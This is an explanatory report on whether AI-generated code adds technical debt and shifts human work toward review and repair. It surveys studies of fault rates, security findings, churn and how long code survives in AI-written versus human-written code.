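# Does AI-generated technical debt shift human work toward repair and oversight?

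## What is technical debt, and how could AI-written code turn it into work for people?

Technical debt refers to choices in code or design that save time now but make later changes slower, costlier or riskier. Programmers have used the term since the 1990s to explain why a program that works today may still be expensive to maintain. The problem has become more pressing since AI systems began to write a large part of new software. By 2025, Microsoft, Meta and Google had each announced that roughly a third of their new code came from AI, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025).

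Some developers and researchers expect that when AI produces code faster than people can examine it, faults and poorly understood passages will remain in the software, and the people who used to write software will end up reviewing it, repairing it and responding when it fails. That prediction combines several claims that can be true or false separately, and testing them requires defining some terms.

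### A loan taken out in code

The comparison with a loan comes from Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managers of cash portfolios. Cunningham's team developed the program from a working prototype and repeatedly rewrote its older parts as they learned more about the finance behind it. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right" code counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

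Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the example of a developer adding a feature to a program with a confusing structure. The feature takes six days instead of the four it would take in a clear structure, and the two extra days are the interest on the debt. Cleaning up the structure would take five days, which is the principal. For one feature, cleaning up first takes longer, at nine days against six. For three similar features it saves a day, because five days of cleaning and twelve of building total seventeen, against eighteen without the clean-up. Fowler acknowledges that real teams estimate these quantities badly, and recommends cleaning up a little at a time in the parts of the program that developers change most.

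As Fowler notes, technical debt differs from a bank loan, which accrues interest as time passes. Bad code slows developers down only when they work on it. So a count of flaws in AI-written code does not measure how many hours people spend dealing with them.

In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a video talk, Cunningham favours releasing code that expresses a partial understanding of the problem as cleanly as possible, then revising it as the understanding improves. Cunningham rejects many programmers' reading of the metaphor as permission to write sloppy code and tidy it up afterwards. If a team only adds features and never reorganises the code, the program ends up containing no understanding at all and every change takes longer than the last. Debt in this sense is the gap between the program and what its developers have learned since they wrote it. AI-written code doesn't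 fit this definition neatly, because a developer can accept code that never expressed anyone's understanding.

### What counts as debt

As the term spread, people began to apply it to almost anything wrong with a program. In April 2016, a group of researchers, practitioners and tool vendors met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and agreed on a narrower definition. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) defines technical debt as design or implementation constructs that are "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes "more costly or impossible". It limits the impact of technical debt to a system's internal qualities, chiefly how easily people can maintain and extend the system. Borg and colleagues reproduce this definition in their experiment on AI assistants. A second Dagstuhl group kept it almost a decade later in *Reframing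 Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025).

The definition excludes faults themselves and ugly code that nobody will change. If tangled pricing code leads a developer to make a mistake that causes a wrong price at a checkout, the debt is the tangled code, and the wrong price is a fault. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) points out that ugly code is not a problem in a system that its owner will soon replace, because nobody is going to change it. Debt also extends beyond code. Wiese's list of types includes missing documentation and third-party libraries that nobody has updated, so a team can build up debt by doing nothing.

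The debt that matters most may be the hardest to count. The 2016 group reported that, in the cases companies supplied, the most significant debt came from design trade-offs, which measures of code quality do not detect. It also found that teams often take on debt without meaning to and discover it during later maintenance.

Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) use the term more loosely in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*. They count the two-digit years that programmers had to correct before 2000 as technical debt, and they trace Southwest Airlines' 2022 breakdown, which stranded more than 16,900 flights, to debt in its crew-scheduling systems. These cases show how large the interest on technical debt can grow, but AI played no part in them, so they are not evidence about AI.

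### One small change, from writing to repair

In an invented example, an online shop decides to offer free shipping on orders above 50 euros. A developer writes the rule, or has an AI tool write it, and saves the work as a commit, which is a recorded change to the project's code. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, each commit shows who made it and when. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that needs approval before it joins the project. In the usual process described in GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated checks run, colleagues discuss the change line by line, the developer revises it, and somebody merges it into the main version.

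Those checks often include static analysis, which automatically checks code for known bad patterns without running it. Suppose the new code contains the figure 50 in three places, for the basket, the checkout and the confirmation email. The tests pass because all three agree, but an analysis tool may still report the repetition as a code smell, a pattern that makes code harder to understand or change but does not break it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written commits in public projects, treats smells as maintainability problems and counts correctness and security errors separately. Avgeriou and colleagues (2025) are stricter and count a smell as debt only if it adds work when the code is changed, which the three copies won't do if the shop never changes its threshold.

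The proposed change then goes through code review, in which someone other than its author reads it and decides whether to approve it. In many projects the final decision is made by a maintainer, a person with the authority to accept changes and the duty to keep the project working. A reviewer who notices the three copies may ask for a single shared setting. Changes made to a contribution after its first submission are called rework. Researchers also track churn, the share of new lines that developers change or delete soon after writing them, often within two weeks. Both are easy to count from a project's history, but they are at best indirect signs of debt. Heavy rework may mean that the submitted code was poor, or that a careful reviewer kept debt out of the project.

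Suppose the reviewer misses the repetition and the shop releases the change. A year later the shop lowers the threshold to 40 euros, and a different developer updates the basket and the email but overlooks the checkout. Customers with a 45-euro order now see free shipping in the basket, but the checkout charges them for it. The hours spent finding the third copy are interest on the debt, and moving the threshold into one place repays the principal.

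If the same slip had taken down the payment page, the shop would have had an incident, which is an outage, data loss or security breach in running software that someone must respond to. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a handbook chapter, divides the response into resolving the incident, by limiting the damage or restoring the service, and managing it, by coordinating the responders and keeping everyone else informed. Here, a serious fault means one that can cause an incident or harm users.

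How long a repair takes depends heavily on whether anyone still knows how the software works. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls a team's loss of this shared understanding "cognitive debt". In Storey's example, a team of students spent a semester building a product, and in week eight simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

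The proposed mechanism is that someone who accepts AI-written code can skip forming a picture of what it does, which writing code by hand, even badly, requires. Storey therefore thinks AI may reduce technical debt, by restructuring code and generating tests, while cognitive debt builds up. One classroom cannot show how common this is. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 practitioner sources, many of them blog posts and company articles, which describe gaps in understanding that accumulate even when the code works and passes its tests. But they searched specifically for accounts of this problem, so the sources show what it looks like but not how common it is, which the review does not try to estimate.

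Developers have always copied code they did not fully understand, and no one person understands all of a large system. The trouble starts when the team as a whole does not know enough. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, describes this as the point when no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict the effect of a change.

### Completion tools, chat assistants and agents

How much a developer understands also depends on the kind of tool. Code completion tools, such as GitHub Copilot (2021), suggest the next few lines as a developer types. Chat assistants, which spread after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, respond to requests in ordinary language and often return whole functions. Both count here as AI coding assistants because a developer directs them step by step. A coding agent takes a task, edits files, runs tests and submits the result with little direction.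 Borg and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples. They describe an agent as planning, executing, validating and revising in a loop until it meets a stopping condition.

A developer using a completion tool watches the code appear, but when an agent writes a change, the first person to read it may be its reviewer.

### From debt to working hours

AI-written code could create two kinds of work for people, remediation and oversight. Remediation means fixing, restructuring or patching code that a project has already accepted, and recovering from incidents. Oversight means reviewing, testing, auditing and approving code before or after release. One can grow without the other, and oversight can grow without any debt, because more code takes more review even when all of it is good. A team that shifts from writing code to reviewing it may therefore be producing more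 code, not more debt.

The prediction that AI-generated debt will shift human work therefore needs four claims:

1. AI-written code adds debt.
2. The debt adds work.
3. People do that work.
4. Those people can catch serious faults.

Any of these can be true even if the next is false. The argument that AI adds debt rests partly on what the tools miss. Anderson and colleagues compare using AI-written code to borrowing at a much higher interest rate, and developers they interviewed said the tools could not see the big picture or follow a project's existing conventions. Those interviews took place in 2025 or earlier, and agents take in more of a project than earlier tools did. One interviewee expected AI to reduce debt rapidly.

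Even if the debt is real, it may add little repair work. A prototype that the team will rewrite anyway can contain plenty of debt without causing much trouble, which is why Anderson and colleagues consider prototypes a relatively safe use of AI. In other cases, repairs worth doing may never happen. Developers told Anderson and colleagues that they "sneak in" repairs during maintenance because managers rarely approve time for them. If the repairs aren't made, the debt slows progress on new features, but no extra repair time appears on timesheets.

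One view is that the work of review and repair falls to experienced developers because AI lets less experienced ones submit more code than they can vouch for. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) defend this view with data from open-source projects in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. The opposing view is that AI will take over both review and repair. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that this will happen for review, leaving people only the highest-stakes decisions.

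People assigned to review AI-written code may not review it well. Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable machine less than its failure rate warrants. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when the output is wrong. A company could therefore move half its developers into review and still release serious faults.

For remediation, a formula shows how the quantities combine:

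**human repair hours = changes × share needing repair × hours per repair × share of repair done by people**

The numbers in this example are invented. A team makes 100 changes a month, 10% of them need repair, and each repair takes 5 hours. People do all the repairs, so they spend 100 × 0.10 × 5 = 50 hours a month on them. AI tools then raise output to 180 changes a month. With the same fault rate and time per repair, repairs take 90 hours, an 80% increase. If agents do half of that work, people spend 45 hours on repairs, less than before the tools. In this example, people's repair hours rise only if they do more than about 56% of the repair work (50 ÷ 90).

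The last factor has to be a share of the hours, not of the repairs. Suppose nine of the 18 repairs are easy and take 2 hours each, while the other nine are hard and take 8 hours each. The total is still 90 hours. If agents do the nine easy repairs, they have done half the repairs, but people are left with 72 of the 90 hours. Cognitive debt would add to those 72 hours by making each hard repair take longer.

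Oversight time has to be calculated separately. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 100 changes takes about 33 hours and reviewing 180 takes 60 hours, whether or not any of them contains a fault. If people also check the agents' repairs, that time counts as oversight too.

Finally, a "shift" toward repair can mean that people spend more hours on it or that it takes up a larger share of their time. Suppose a team used to spend 500 hours a month writing code and 50 repairing it, so that repair took 9% of the total. With AI, writing falls to 250 hours and human repair to 45. People spend five fewer hours on repair, but it now takes up 15% of their time. A survey of how developers divide their week would therefore show a move toward repair, even though a count of hours would show a decline.

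## Does AI-written code contain more faults than code written by people?

Most studies that compare AI-written and human code from real projects find similar fault rates, and some find slightly lower rates for AI. Raw model output, which no developer has tested or edited, is less secure than human code in some programming languages. One of the largest counts of faults in AI-written code does not compare it with human code. Because people's code also has faults, AI adds to repair work only if its code is worse than what people would have written, or if it produces so much more code that the total number of faults still rises.

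### Half a million issues

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* tracks AI-written code from the commit that introduced it through to the project's latest version. The researchers searched GitHub's public activity records from January 2024 to October 2025 for traces that AI tools leave in commits, such as an account name, an email address or a line crediting the tool as co-author. They kept projects with at least 100 stars and searched each project's full history for more AI commits. They then limited the sample to five tools (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) and to production code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which left 302,579 commits in 6,299 projects.

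The team ran the same static analysis tools on each changed file as it was before and after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only in the earlier version. They then searched the project's latest version for each introduced issue, matching it by the rule broken and the surrounding code because line numbers shift as people edit a file.

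The tools reported 484,366 introduced issues. Code smells made up 89.3% of them, typically unused variables or error handlers that suppress every error. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, which can make a program fail when it runs, and 4.7% were security issues. Most of the correctness issues (23,856 of 28,931) were references to something the code never defined. In one case, Devin added a call that passed on a nonexistent variable, "cache", and the maintainer removed it 42 days later. Of the issues the team could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version.

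AI commits also remove issues. They fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a slight net reduction. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and added more correctness issues than they removed. The researchers suggest that handling these problems takes a deeper understanding of the program than handling smells. Another possible explanation is that new features bring new database queries and file handling, so a growing project will probably gain more security warnings than it loses, whoever writes the code. Without figures for human commits, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

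The researchers deliberately left out a comparison with human-written code. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a group of unmarked commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. The reason is fair, but without a comparison, the study can't show whether its average of 1.6 issues per commit is high or low.

The 77.3% of issues that disappeared were not all deliberately repaired, because an issue also counts as gone if someone deletes or rewrites its file. Survival doesn't fall steadily with age. Of issues less than three months old, 21.3% were still there, compared with 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% beyond that. If developers were steadily working through a backlog, the share should drop from each group to the next, although the groups may also differ in their mix of tools and projects.

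The total number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026, mostly because people were using the tools more. The study's newest three-month group contains 85% more AI commits and 64% more surviving issues than the group before it, so surviving issues per commit fell from about 0.39 to 0.35.

Two of the researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand and judged about 14% to be false alarms. They also found that in about 15% of cases the pipeline had wrongly recorded whether the issue survived.

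A bigger problem is that the paper's figures for how many AI commits introduce any issue are inconsistent. The overall figure is 27,677 commits, or 9.1%. Yet the figures for individual tools run from 17.4% for Copilot to 29.1% for Gemini, and an average can't be lower than every number that goes into it. Even at 17.4%, the count would be about 52,600 commits. The paper gives no denominator for the percentages by tool, so the two sets of figures cannot be reconciled. The total number of issues is more reliable, because each tool's average per commit, multiplied by its number of commits, adds up to almost exactly 484,366. By either set of figures, more than 70% of AI commits introduced no issue that the detection tools could find, and the issues were concentrated in the rest.

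### Telling who wrote the code

Comparing AI-written code with human-written code requires knowing which code AI wrote, and this is hard to determine. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for signs of AI tools and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Searching only for the tool's own account, which they say is the signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Even the larger count is a minimum. Copilot's settings file appeared in 92,276 projects in late 2024, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed signs of the tool.

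Whether researchers study pull requests or commits also affects which tools and tasks they sample. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate public dataset but left only 843 identifiable commits. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and a larger number of commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. These differences can lead studies of pull requests and studies of commits to different conclusions about AI-written code.

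Hidden AI use in code labelled as human-written can also make the measured difference smaller. As a made-up example, suppose AI code has 12 faults per 1,000 lines and human code has 8. If AI wrote 30% of the "human" sample, that sample will average 9.2 faults, and the measured gap will shrink from 4 to 2.8. When a study finds no difference between recent AI and human code, hidden AI use may be part of the reason.

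### Matched code from the same projects

Researchers can avoid the contamination by taking the human code from before AI arrived. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found AI-written code through comments in which developers credited a tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They filtered out comments about other uses of AI and worked out which function or file each remaining comment referred to. When they checked samples by hand, the code was what the comment claimed in 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

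They then looked for up to two pieces of human code to compare with each AI piece. The human code had to come from the same project and programming language, preferably from a nearby folder, and usually had to be within 20% of the AI code's length. It also had to predate the project's first visible AI commit and come from a period when the project's size was stable. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units and for 7,471 whole files.

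CodeQL, a static analysis tool, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates for high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52. Much of the overall gap comes from the two most common types of alert, which concern unused or ineffective code and account for 44.6% of the AI alerts and 51.0% of the human ones. Without them, the rates are roughly 5.6 for AI code and 6.6 for human code. Human code may have more of these alerts because it is older and has had more time to accumulate unused code.

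The average also combines languages with opposite results. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but fewer in C++, Java and Python. Most of the AI code in the sample came from ChatGPT and similar general-purpose models, and developers who credit a tool in a comment may be more careful than those who don't. The result is weak evidence about agents that write whole changes themselves. Mao and colleagues also found more follow-up changes to the AI code over the next 30 to 90 days, which is relevant to how easy it is to maintain.

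### The same function, written twice

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, avoided the attribution problem by generating the AI code themselves. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each write a version of every function from its description. They then checked all the functions with static analysis tools. The table shows the share of functions with at least one finding.

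| Language | Defects, people | Defects, three models | Security, people | Security, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55.5% | 38.7–62.5% | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Java | 34.3% | 27.2–69.9% | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% |
| C | 45.9% | 42.4–49.3% | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% |

For defects, the choice of model matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote the function. In each language, at least one model did better than people and at least one did worse, though only barely in C. Some of the defects counted may also not be faults. Nearly half of those found in human-written Python involve access to parts of a program that are private by convention, which Improta and colleagues describe as common and often intentional in open-source projects.

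The security results are worse for AI. In Python and Java, code from all three models had security findings in a larger share of functions than human code did, and in Java even the best model had twice the human rate. The results for C are mixed. Human code had the most findings in total, and half of those were classic buffer overflows (writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data).

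The AI functions were also only about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the models left out code for handling errors and unusual cases. If so, the human functions did more, and counting findings per function makes AI code look better than it is.

AI code looks worse here than in Mao and colleagues' sample because the models worked from a single description, with no surrounding project, no tests to run and nobody to reject a bad answer. Code in a real project has been tested and reviewed. Developers discard some suggestions and correct others, so the fault rate of accepted code reflects both the team and the tool. AI code that ends up as clean as human code may have taken more human work to check, which a count of faults doesn't measure.

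Checking can begin before code is committed to the project's history. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined working sessions in a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of the 105 cases where the AI generated code (14.3%), it introduced an error and corrected it before committing. Eight of those errors were in the tests and four were in the program itself. Studies of commit history miss these errors as well as those that human programmers correct before committing, so there is no human rate for comparison.

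### Agents' pull requests

Studies of coding agents usually compare the agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects and period. This removes the age difference in Mao and colleagues' design, but the human group can again include hidden AI use.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, analysed 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Among the pull requests whose code could be checked, 2.9% of the agents' contained a security smell, against 4.6% of the human ones. Within 90 days of merging, 6.1% of Codex's changes were recorded as reversed, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. The reversal rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ detectably from the rate for people.

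Codex supplied nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so the pooled results largely describe one product. The measure of reversals is also loose, because it counts any later commit to the most-changed file if the message looks like a reversal, even if the commit undoes somebody else's edit. Khosravani and Mockus, who looked at commits, report much lower rates, with 1.1% for Claude Code against 1.6% for people in the same projects. OpenHands, an open-source agent, did worse than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

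Counting reversals finds only the changes that someone undid completely. Researchers can also start from a bug fix and trace back to the change that probably caused the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) did this for 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people in Python projects. The agents' changes were linked to later bugs about as often as people's or slightly less often, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

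Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version of the method, checking who had made the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But the calculation covers only fixes that people committed, so it leaves out faults that an agent introduced and later fixed. This could make Claude Code look better than it is, since more than half of its own commits in those projects contained bug-fix keywords.

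Two comparisons extend into 2026 or were published late that year, and both find little difference. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines code that sets up servers and cloud services. Across 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests, 10.4% of the agents' and 10.3% of the humans' introduced a smell from the study's list. The agents' odds of introducing one could plausibly be anywhere from 17% lower to 25% higher than the humans', which rules out a large difference but not a modest one. Both agents and humans introduced most of their smells when first creating the infrastructure.

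*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and Salzano, 2026) compared test code in 114,134 Java pull requests, with and without agent involvement, merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Test smells differed only marginally. Within the same project, pull requests with agent involvement had 1.65 times the odds of changing test code, and they added tests more often but modified and deleted existing ones less often. More tests may catch more faults, but somebody also has to maintain them.

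### Whole projects, before and after

Comparing individual changes can miss damage that builds up across a project, such as parts that no longer fit together. In *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, Niemeyer and Wessel (2026) studied 1,091 open-source Python projects with an interrupted time series. This method measures a trend before an event, here the adoption of generative AI, and checks whether the trend changes afterwards.

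The results varied with project size. In small and medium projects, code debt began to build up faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable, and architectural debt, which concerns how a system's main parts depend on each other, fell faster than before. But design debt, which usually refers to how the code inside those parts is organised, increased significantly.

Large projects often have stricter review and more automatic checks, which might explain why their code debt held steady, but this is a guess and doesn't explain the rise in design debt. Researchers using this method also can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes around the same time unless they follow similar projects that did not adopt AI.

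Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, compared 50 long-lived Java and Python projects as they stood in 2021 (before ChatGPT), 2024 and 2026 (when all of them showed traces of coding agents). The density of bugs reported by SonarQube, another static analysis tool, stayed roughly level. The density of code smells was 7.34% lower in 2026 than in 2021, and the estimated time needed to fix maintainability problems, relative to the size of the code, was 10.98% lower. Marchezan and colleagues do not credit AI with the improvement, since developers may have cleaned up their code or adopted better checking tools. Still, if agents had been adding a lot of poor code, some of it should have shown up in these measures. These results from established projects are weak evidence about the small ones where Niemeyer and Wessel saw debt accelerate.

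### Do newer models write cleaner code?

Most of the code in these comparisons dates from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) gave the same programming tasks to thirteen models, including the strongest available in October 2026. More capable models left fewer problems per 1,000 lines, with correlations of −0.96 for maintainability issues and −0.97 for security issues (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Fault rates measured on older models are therefore probably higher than those of the best current models on the same work.

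AI-written code is still much less likely to be secure than to work. On SusVibes, a benchmark that tests for both, every frontier model produced working code more often than secure code, by 38 to 44 percentage points. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on 600 tasks drawn from the most fault-prone in their collection. It produced defects on about two-thirds of them and security findings on about a third, but given how the tasks were chosen, these rates don't describe ordinary work.

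Better models may lower the fault rate less in real projects than on fixed tasks, because developers are likely to give a better model harder work and check its code less.

### Faults per change and faults in total

Even where AI and human code are equally clean line by line, a reviewer may be more likely to find a problem in an AI pull request because it contains more code. In Kraishan's data, the typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the typical human one changed 52. Security smells appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, although the difference in smells per line was negligible.

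The total number of smells can also rise while the number per line falls. In Marchezan and colleagues' sample, the typical project's code grew by about 6% to 9% a year. At that pace, a project would be 40% to 50% larger after five years and, even with 7.34% fewer smells per line, would contain roughly 30% to 40% more smells than it started with. The median growth rate was slightly lower after agents were introduced, but the difference was not statistically significant. So AI doesn't necessarily make a codebase grow faster, at least in established open-source projects.

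Bug fixes can make up a larger share of commits even when their number hasn't risen. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found this in open-source projects after they adopted AI. The number of bug fixes stayed the same or dropped, and their share grew only because other commits fell more sharply. The average number of source-code commits per month fell from 13.4 to 4.7.

In the repair formula, the share of changes needing repair may therefore stay about the same when a team adopts AI, even if the number and size of its changes shift considerably. Data from one company fit this pattern. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature.

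## Is AI-written code harder to maintain later?

Fault counts describe code at about the time a project accepts it, but people later return to it to add features, fix bugs or adapt it. If AI-written code takes longer to change, it adds work even when it has no more faults than human-written code.

So far, projects do not seem to change code written by AI agents any sooner than code written by humans. A randomised trial also found no significant difference in how long new developers took to extend code written with and without AI. But open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor ended up with more complex code, and developers report trouble finding out why AI-written code is the way it is.

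### Churn, copies and neglected old code

An early warning came from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring software development. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) sorted 153 million changed lines from commercial and open-source projects by type of change. They also measured churn, the share of lines revised or reverted within two weeks of being written.

| Year | Churn | Moved lines | Copied and pasted lines |
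|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% |

When developers reorganise a program, they often move code so that several parts can share it. Copying code instead leaves the kind of repetition that caused trouble in the free-shipping example.

Harding and Kloster did not know which lines AI had written. They assumed that Copilot use was zero in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and reported a correlation of 0.98 between this assumed use and churn. Almost any two quantities that rise over the same few years will correlate that strongly. The fall in moved lines fits the assumed figures less well, because the share dropped more in 2022 (4.3 points) than in 2023 (3.6 points), when assumed Copilot use was much higher. Moved lines are also measured as a share of all changed lines, so their share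 can fall simply because people are adding more new code.

The trends continued, and by 2025 moved code had fallen below 10% of changes and copied code had reached 18%, according to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*. A third round of analysis covered 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication was up 81% on the period before AI, and that changes to code untouched for more than a year had fallen 74% since 2023. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause was up 47%, and Harding points out that maintainers will eventually have to work out which of those error handlers were intentional. Churn, the lead finding of the 2024 report, rose "only somewhat", Harding says.

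Churn is only an indirect sign of debt. A developer who commits half a feature on Monday and finishes it on Thursday also creates churn, and the two-week limit excludes the period when debt usually becomes a serious problem. Duplication and neglect of old code are closer to what people mean by debt.

GitClear has since begun to measure AI use directly in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, using data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code for each developer. In January 2026 the company reported that heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much code that lasted. Suppose a non-user writes 100 lasting lines and 5 that churn, a churn rate of 4.8%. A heavy user would then have 45 churned lines and 400 to 1,000 lasting ones, a rate between 10.1% and 4.3%. In this example, the heavy user's churn rate could be anywhere from slightly below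 the non-user's to about double it. GitClear also cautions that the productivity gap partly reflects which developers use AI most.

### How long agents' code stays unchanged

If agents write throwaway code, projects should change it sooner than human code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this on 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged pull requests to 215 open-source projects. The study followed each line from the merge until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project.

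Rahman and colleagues' main result is a hazard ratio of 0.83. The hazard is the rate at which people change lines that nobody has changed yet, and the ratio divides the hazard for agents' lines by the hazard for human lines. So at any given moment, an untouched agent line was about 17% less likely than an untouched human line to be the next to change. By the end of 2025, people had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones.

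Those figures give every pull request the same weight, however long it is. To explain why, Rahman and colleagues imagine a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the human lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. In the real data, a single pull request contained 41.6% of Devin's lines. When every line counts equally, the ratio is 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be due to chance.

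The first two weeks test GitClear's worry about churn most directly, and in that period the ratio was 1.01. People changed 9.6% of human-written lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 8.3% of those from the other four agents. The agents' advantage appeared only later, and part of it may be due to timing, since most projects merged code from those four agents later in the year than the human code. When Rahman and colleagues compared code from those agents with human code merged into the same project in the same month, the ratio was 0.96, though few months contained both kinds.

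The results mostly describe Copilot, Codex and Devin as they were in mid-2025. Claude Code contributed 31 pull requests and Cursor 44, and both had ratios well above 1, but the ranges were too wide to interpret.

Other researchers have reached different answers. Mao and colleagues, for example, found more follow-up changes to AI code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked commits in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. It found no significant difference in how fast people changed agents' code overall, but the rate of corrective changes to that code, such as bug fixes and reversals, was 46% higher. Within a project, a larger share of agent code in one month was also associated with more corrective work the next month, including by people.

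That would be direct evidence of extra repair work, but it depends on how researchers decide what a commit was for. Xia and Miller sorted commits mainly by keywords and standard labels in their messages, and used a language model for unclear cases. One of them checked 100 commits by hand and agreed closely with the result. Rahman and colleagues also sorted commits by keyword. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also showed that a keyword rule can misclassify many commits. The rule searched for "auth" to find security work, but it also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which raised the share of commits classed as testing or security from 3.9% to 29.7%.

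In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then reran the designs of five published studies on their own data. They reproduced Xia and Miller's finding of no overall difference, but the finding on corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. AI-written code may therefore need extra repair work, but the question is not settled.

If AI-written code is harder to maintain, a lack of review may explain part of the difference. Xia and Miller found that maintenance on agents' code was roughly 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review. Projects that skip review may be postponing the work until after the merge, although they probably differ in other ways too.

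### What a surviving line means

Studies of how long code survives are easy to get wrong, and Gurov (2026) corrects several of his own earlier results in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*. He followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects but did not compare AI with human code. Half of all lines were gone within 1.3 years if he counted a line as gone whenever someone moved or edited it, but within 3.0 years if he followed lines through moves and rewrites.

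Lines also tend to disappear together. Of the 11 million deletions Gurov recorded, 45% came from removing whole files. A line's disappearance therefore often reflects a decision about a feature rather than the quality of the line, just as many of the issues in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* disappeared without a deliberate repair. One such decision can remove thousands of lines, so a study that treats each line as an independent observation will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. When Gurov accounted for this, nine of fifteen apparently significant effects on removal were no longer significant.

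The same correction changes the result for Devin. In their second study, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the survival analysis. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code, but only 3 did once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. That is no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. For the other agents, mostly Copilot, almost none of the 88 versions showed people changing the code sooner than human code.

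Even a well-measured survival rate doesn't explain why code stays unchanged. The code may work and suit its purpose, or developers may find it so confusing that they build around it. GitClear's figures on neglected old code would fit the second explanation. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that surviving code isn't necessarily good and may be in a part of the program that people rarely change. They traced about a quarter of the agents' survival advantage to the files the agents had worked on. Agents other than Devin also put more of their lines into tests (35.6%, against 24.1% for people), which developers change less often, but adjusting for this did not eliminate the advantage.

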